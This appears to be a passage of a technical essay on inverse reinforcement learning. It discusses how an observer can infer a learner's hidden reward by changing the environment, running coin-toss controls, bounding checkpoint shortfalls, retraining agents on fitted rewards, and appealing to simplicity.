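When the judge errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the most informative pairs are those that are nearly tied. Estimating a true win rate of 50% as 51% throws off the inferred gap in return by 0.04, while estimating 98% as 99% throws it off by 0.70. Drago and colleagues find this counterintuitive and suggest that it may be a limitation of the model. Many runs from the same checkpoint are about equally good, so comparing them is informative under this model. But their method assumes that the observer can construct any trajectory. A checkpoint supplies only its own runs, so these comparisons give no information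 about the reward for things it never does.

### Changing the environment

Engineers can also create the conflict on purpose by putting the mark at the top of a ramp and training the robot again with the same reward. The robot will probably take fewer low-effort steps as it gets better at reaching the mark, which gives the same kind of inequality as the second robot. The reward has to stay on during this training. Running an old checkpoint on the ramp would show only what the robot has already learned to do, as when the CoinRun agent ran past the coin that the experimenters had moved.

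There are stronger results for agents that have finished learning. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an optimal agent that earns an entropy bonus with a known weight $\lambda$. In one environment, its policy $\pi$ determines the reward only up to potential shaping. For any function $v$, the reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]$$

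makes $\pi$ optimal, and $v(s)$ is then the value of state $s$. If the same agent also learns in a second environment, the same reward has to satisfy another equation of this form, with a new policy, new transition probabilities and new values. With 100 states and four actions, setting the two expressions equal gives 400 equations for 200 unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, the observer can recover the reward up to an added constant. Seeing the agent act under two different discount factors can achieve the same.

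Some differences between rewards never show up in behavior. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a negative result for tasks with a variable that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather. As long as a robot can't make it rain, a bonus for every rainy step never changes what the robot does, however many environments the observer tries.

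Changing the environment can also reveal when a reward only records habits. Rawat and Rust (2026) discuss the trivial reward $\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of this problem in economics and machine learning. The formula above gives this reward when $\lambda$ is 1 and $v$ is zero everywhere. It explains the agent's behaviour perfectly in the original environment, but it can make wrong predictions once actions have different effects. The log density ratio that time labels recover has a similar weakness, because it records how the learner's habits changed. This matters to economists because they often want to predict behaviour under new conditions. For example, one study in the survey estimated the preferences of Danish car buyers under a heavy tax on new cars, in order to predict what they would do if the tax fell.

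According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an observer who can choose any environment needs only on the order of $\log(d/\epsilon)$ environments to find a reward on $d$ states to within $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, going from 100 states to 10,000 increases the number of environments by only half. But someone must train an agent on the hidden reward in each environment. An outside auditor can rarely arrange that alone, though a developer could train the agents and hand over the recordings without disclosing the reward.

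### Control runs

In a control run, the observer trains the same learner on an uninformative reward, such as a coin toss, to see which statistics still change. The Qwen model's accuracy rose in the coin-toss experiments in mathematics, so a rise in its accuracy is weak evidence that its developers rewarded correct answers. A control run requires the learner's code and starting point, but not the true reward.

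A constant reward is not always a neutral control. If the robot can end a run early by falling, one point per step rewards it for staying upright. In GRPO, a constant reward produces no updates, so the control run would not show any trend that appears only once the model starts to change. Setting the reward by coin toss avoids this problem because it still produces updates.

A control run can remove a reason for believing that a trend reflects the reward. If entropy falls just as fast when the reward is a coin toss, its fall in the real run is no evidence that the true reward favors certainty. But the control doesn't exclude any reward, because its learner had a different reward and its recordings therefore give no inequality for the true one.

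Controls also miss the by-products of learning the task. A robot rewarded by coin toss would probably never learn to walk, so it would not develop a less wasteful gait. Low-effort steps would become more common in the real run but not in the control, and the observer might conclude that the engineers had rewarded them.

Subtracting the trend in the control run from the trend in the real run shows how the reward affected a statistic, but not whether the statistic itself earned reward. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, the model's use of Python rose under coin-toss rewards but eventually fell under correct rewards. Late in training, the subtraction would probably give a negative number, as if the developers had penalised code. For accuracy, it would leave only 7.7 of the 29.1 points gained, although correctness was the only thing that earned a reward.

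The correction can also be too large or too small. GRPO's division by answer length tends to lengthen wrong answers, so its effect depends on how often the model is wrong, which in turn depends on the reward. The length trend under a coin-toss reward therefore differs from the trend the real run would have had without its reward.

### Knowing how good each checkpoint was

An observer may know roughly how well a learner was doing without knowing what it was rewarded for. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* uses this kind of knowledge about several imperfect demonstrators. Each demonstrator has a known bound on its shortfall, the gap between its return and the best possible return. A reward remains a candidate if, under that reward, each demonstrator's shortfall is within its bound.

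In the robot example, suppose a run that reaches the mark can include at most 23 low-effort steps, while other runs can include up to 50. The table gives checkpoint 4's shortfall as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible returns.

| Weights | Best return | Worst return | Checkpoint 4 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| (0, 1) | 50 | 0 | 23 | 54% |
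| (−9, 1) | 50 | −9 | 15.8 | 58% |
| (22, 1) | 50 | 0 | 40.6 | 19% |

A bound of 25% removes (0, 1) and (−9, 1) without a second learner. It can't remove (22, 1), which satisfies every bound that the true reward satisfies. A constant reward also satisfies these bounds, because every policy is optimal under it.

A new demonstrator shrinks the feasible set exactly when its shortfall under at least one reward still in the set exceeds the observer's bound on that shortfall. Early checkpoints help little. Checkpoint 1 falls short by 90% under the true reward but by only 80% under the low-effort count, so any valid bound on it must be at least 90% and cannot remove the count.

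New behaviour can also shrink the set. Suppose the earlier demonstrators visited $N$ state-action pairs, and a new demonstrator spends a share $\alpha$ of its time on other pairs, with later steps discounted. A bound below $\alpha/N$ is then enough. With $N = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound must be below 0.0005. This looks very strict partly because the rewards are scaled to sum to one, which makes the average reward tiny too.

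The paper proves two guarantees about how close the surviving rewards come to making the truly optimal policy optimal. The error is that policy's largest shortfall under any surviving reward. One guarantee relies on good demonstrators. Let $d^*$ be the share of discounted time that the optimal policy spends on each combination of state and action, and let $d$ be the same for some mixture of the demonstrators, whose bounds average $\epsilon$. The error is then at most

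$$\|d - d^*\|_1 + \epsilon,$$

where the first term adds up the differences between the two sets of shares. A last checkpoint that is nearly optimal, with a tight bound, would make this small.

The other guarantee requires a varied enough set of demonstrators, none of which has to be close to optimal. For every seriously wrong reward, the set must include a demonstrator whose shortfall is close to its bound under some correct reward. Switching from that correct reward to the wrong one must also raise the optimal policy's return by more than it raises the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's shortfall then exceeds its bound under the wrong reward, which rules that reward out.

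An experiment tested this second case on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a standard method that treats all the demonstrators as noisy experts and fits one reward to their pooled data, the shortfall barely fell, from 0.564 to 0.550. Successive checkpoints of one learner are less likely to expose different errors because, unlike these demonstrators, they mostly share the same skills.

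It is hard to say where a bound for each checkpoint would come from. The learner's true scores would provide one, but an observer who has them can already see what the reward function outputs. Some bandit algorithms come with a guarantee on how much reward they lose, but neural networks rarely do. In a game, a bound might come from knowing that the learner has beaten a strong player. A learner that has stopped improving may be stuck with a poor solution, such as crawling, rather than near its best.

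The paper suggests tuning unknown bounds by starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching validation performance and how badly the constraints are violated. But measuring performance requires the true reward, which is what we are trying to find. Tightening alone favours rewards under which the learner already looks nearly optimal. In the robot example, tightening the bound from 25% to 19% would remove the true reward and keep (22, 1).

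Known performance gaps are more informative than time labels, which show only that each gap is positive. If the observer knows that one demonstrator beats another by at least a certain amount, a constant reward no longer fits. The gaps also add up along a chain of comparisons, which gives a minimum distance between the best and worst returns. On the scale used in the table, the true return rises by 0.30 between checkpoints 2 and 3, while the return under (22, 1) rises by only 0.19, and under the other two wrong rewards it rises by 0.06 or less. Knowing that the true gap is at least 0.25 would therefore rule out all three wrong rewards. Any remaining reward that still gave credit for low effort would make a success worth at least 55 low-effort steps, so a robot trained on it would walk. To establish a minimum gap like this, someone has to measure the learner's true progress.

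### Retraining as a test

T-REX ends by training a new agent on the fitted reward, and an observer can use this step to test that reward. A robot trained on (22, 1) should end up lying still, while the original learner reached the mark in 80% of its runs and was still improving. This difference counts against (22, 1) if both robots had the same algorithm, starting policy and amount of training. Otherwise it may only mean that one robot got further in its learning than the other. The test is stricter if the observer compares the two at every checkpoint, on statistics not used in the fit.

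The test is informative only if rival rewards would lead to different results. The coin-toss and correct rewards both greatly improved the Qwen model's accuracy, so reproducing that improvement would not distinguish them. The observer should therefore also train agents on the rival rewards, with several seeds each to show how much runs vary by chance, which takes a lot of compute.

Some wrong rewards pass this test no matter how many runs the observer collects. The trivial reward $\ln \pi$ equals the true reward plus a potential-shaping term when $\pi$ is the optimal policy with an entropy bonus of weight one, so a learner that makes exact soft policy improvements goes through the same sequence of policies under both rewards. Real algorithms may learn faster or slower with shaping, but only a changed environment reliably separates the two rewards.

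If the new agent behaves badly, comparing its return under the fitted reward with that of the original learner's last checkpoint helps to show why. If the new agent's return is higher, the fitted reward scores the bad behaviour as better, so the reward is at fault, as it was in the experiments by Tien and colleagues. If it is lower, the new training run has failed and we learn little about the reward. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. The agent that lured Coily off the board in Q\*bert did something new that happened to score well, and only the true score could show that this was an improvement.

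### Is the simplest reward the right one?

Several rewards will usually remain. Choosing the simplest doesn't help much with the robot, because a reward for success and a reward for low effort use one feature each. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a more general reason not to rely on simplicity. They consider an observer who knows all of a person's behaviour but not how rational the person is. This observer has to infer both a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. Any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner is strange enough.

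One can measure the simplicity of a planner and reward together by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. By this measure, three absurd combinations are always among the simplest.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for each action that the observed policy would take |
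| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one point for each action that the observed policy would take |

All of these combinations of a reward and a planner can be built from the observed policy with a few extra lines of code. Any other combination also has to produce that policy, so in a reasonable programming language it can't be much shorter than these. If the reward's sign is reversed and the planner reverses it back, the behaviour is the same and the program is about as long. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish a person who is fairly good at pursuing a goal from one who is equally bad at pursuing its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what counts as rational, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

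They also argue that a realistic account of a person would be much longer than the absurd ones, because it would have to specify every bias. This argument is not a proof. Critics reply that a realistic account may be long and still be the shortest way to generate such complicated behaviour, in which case the absurd ones would be slightly longer. They add that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that physicists can't use simplicity to find useful laws, since a "law" could just list everything that happens in the universe.

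The physics comparison is less convincing for the reversed signs. Two theories of physics that differ by a double negation make the same predictions, so it doesn't matter which one a physicist picks. A reward and its negative also predict the same behaviour when each is paired with its own planner, but an engineer who trains a new agent on the reward alone gets opposite results depending on which of the two they pick.

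For a learner, the planner is the training algorithm. The assumption that later behaviour is better concerns this planner, and it rules out a learner that gets steadily worse at the opposite task. An observer who can read the training code is in a much better position than one studying a person, because only the reward is unknown. Preferring the simplest reward can still lead to the wrong one, since engineers don't always choose the simplest. In the running tasks, for example, the true reward combined forward speed with a penalty for large torques, although a reward for speed alone would have been simpler.
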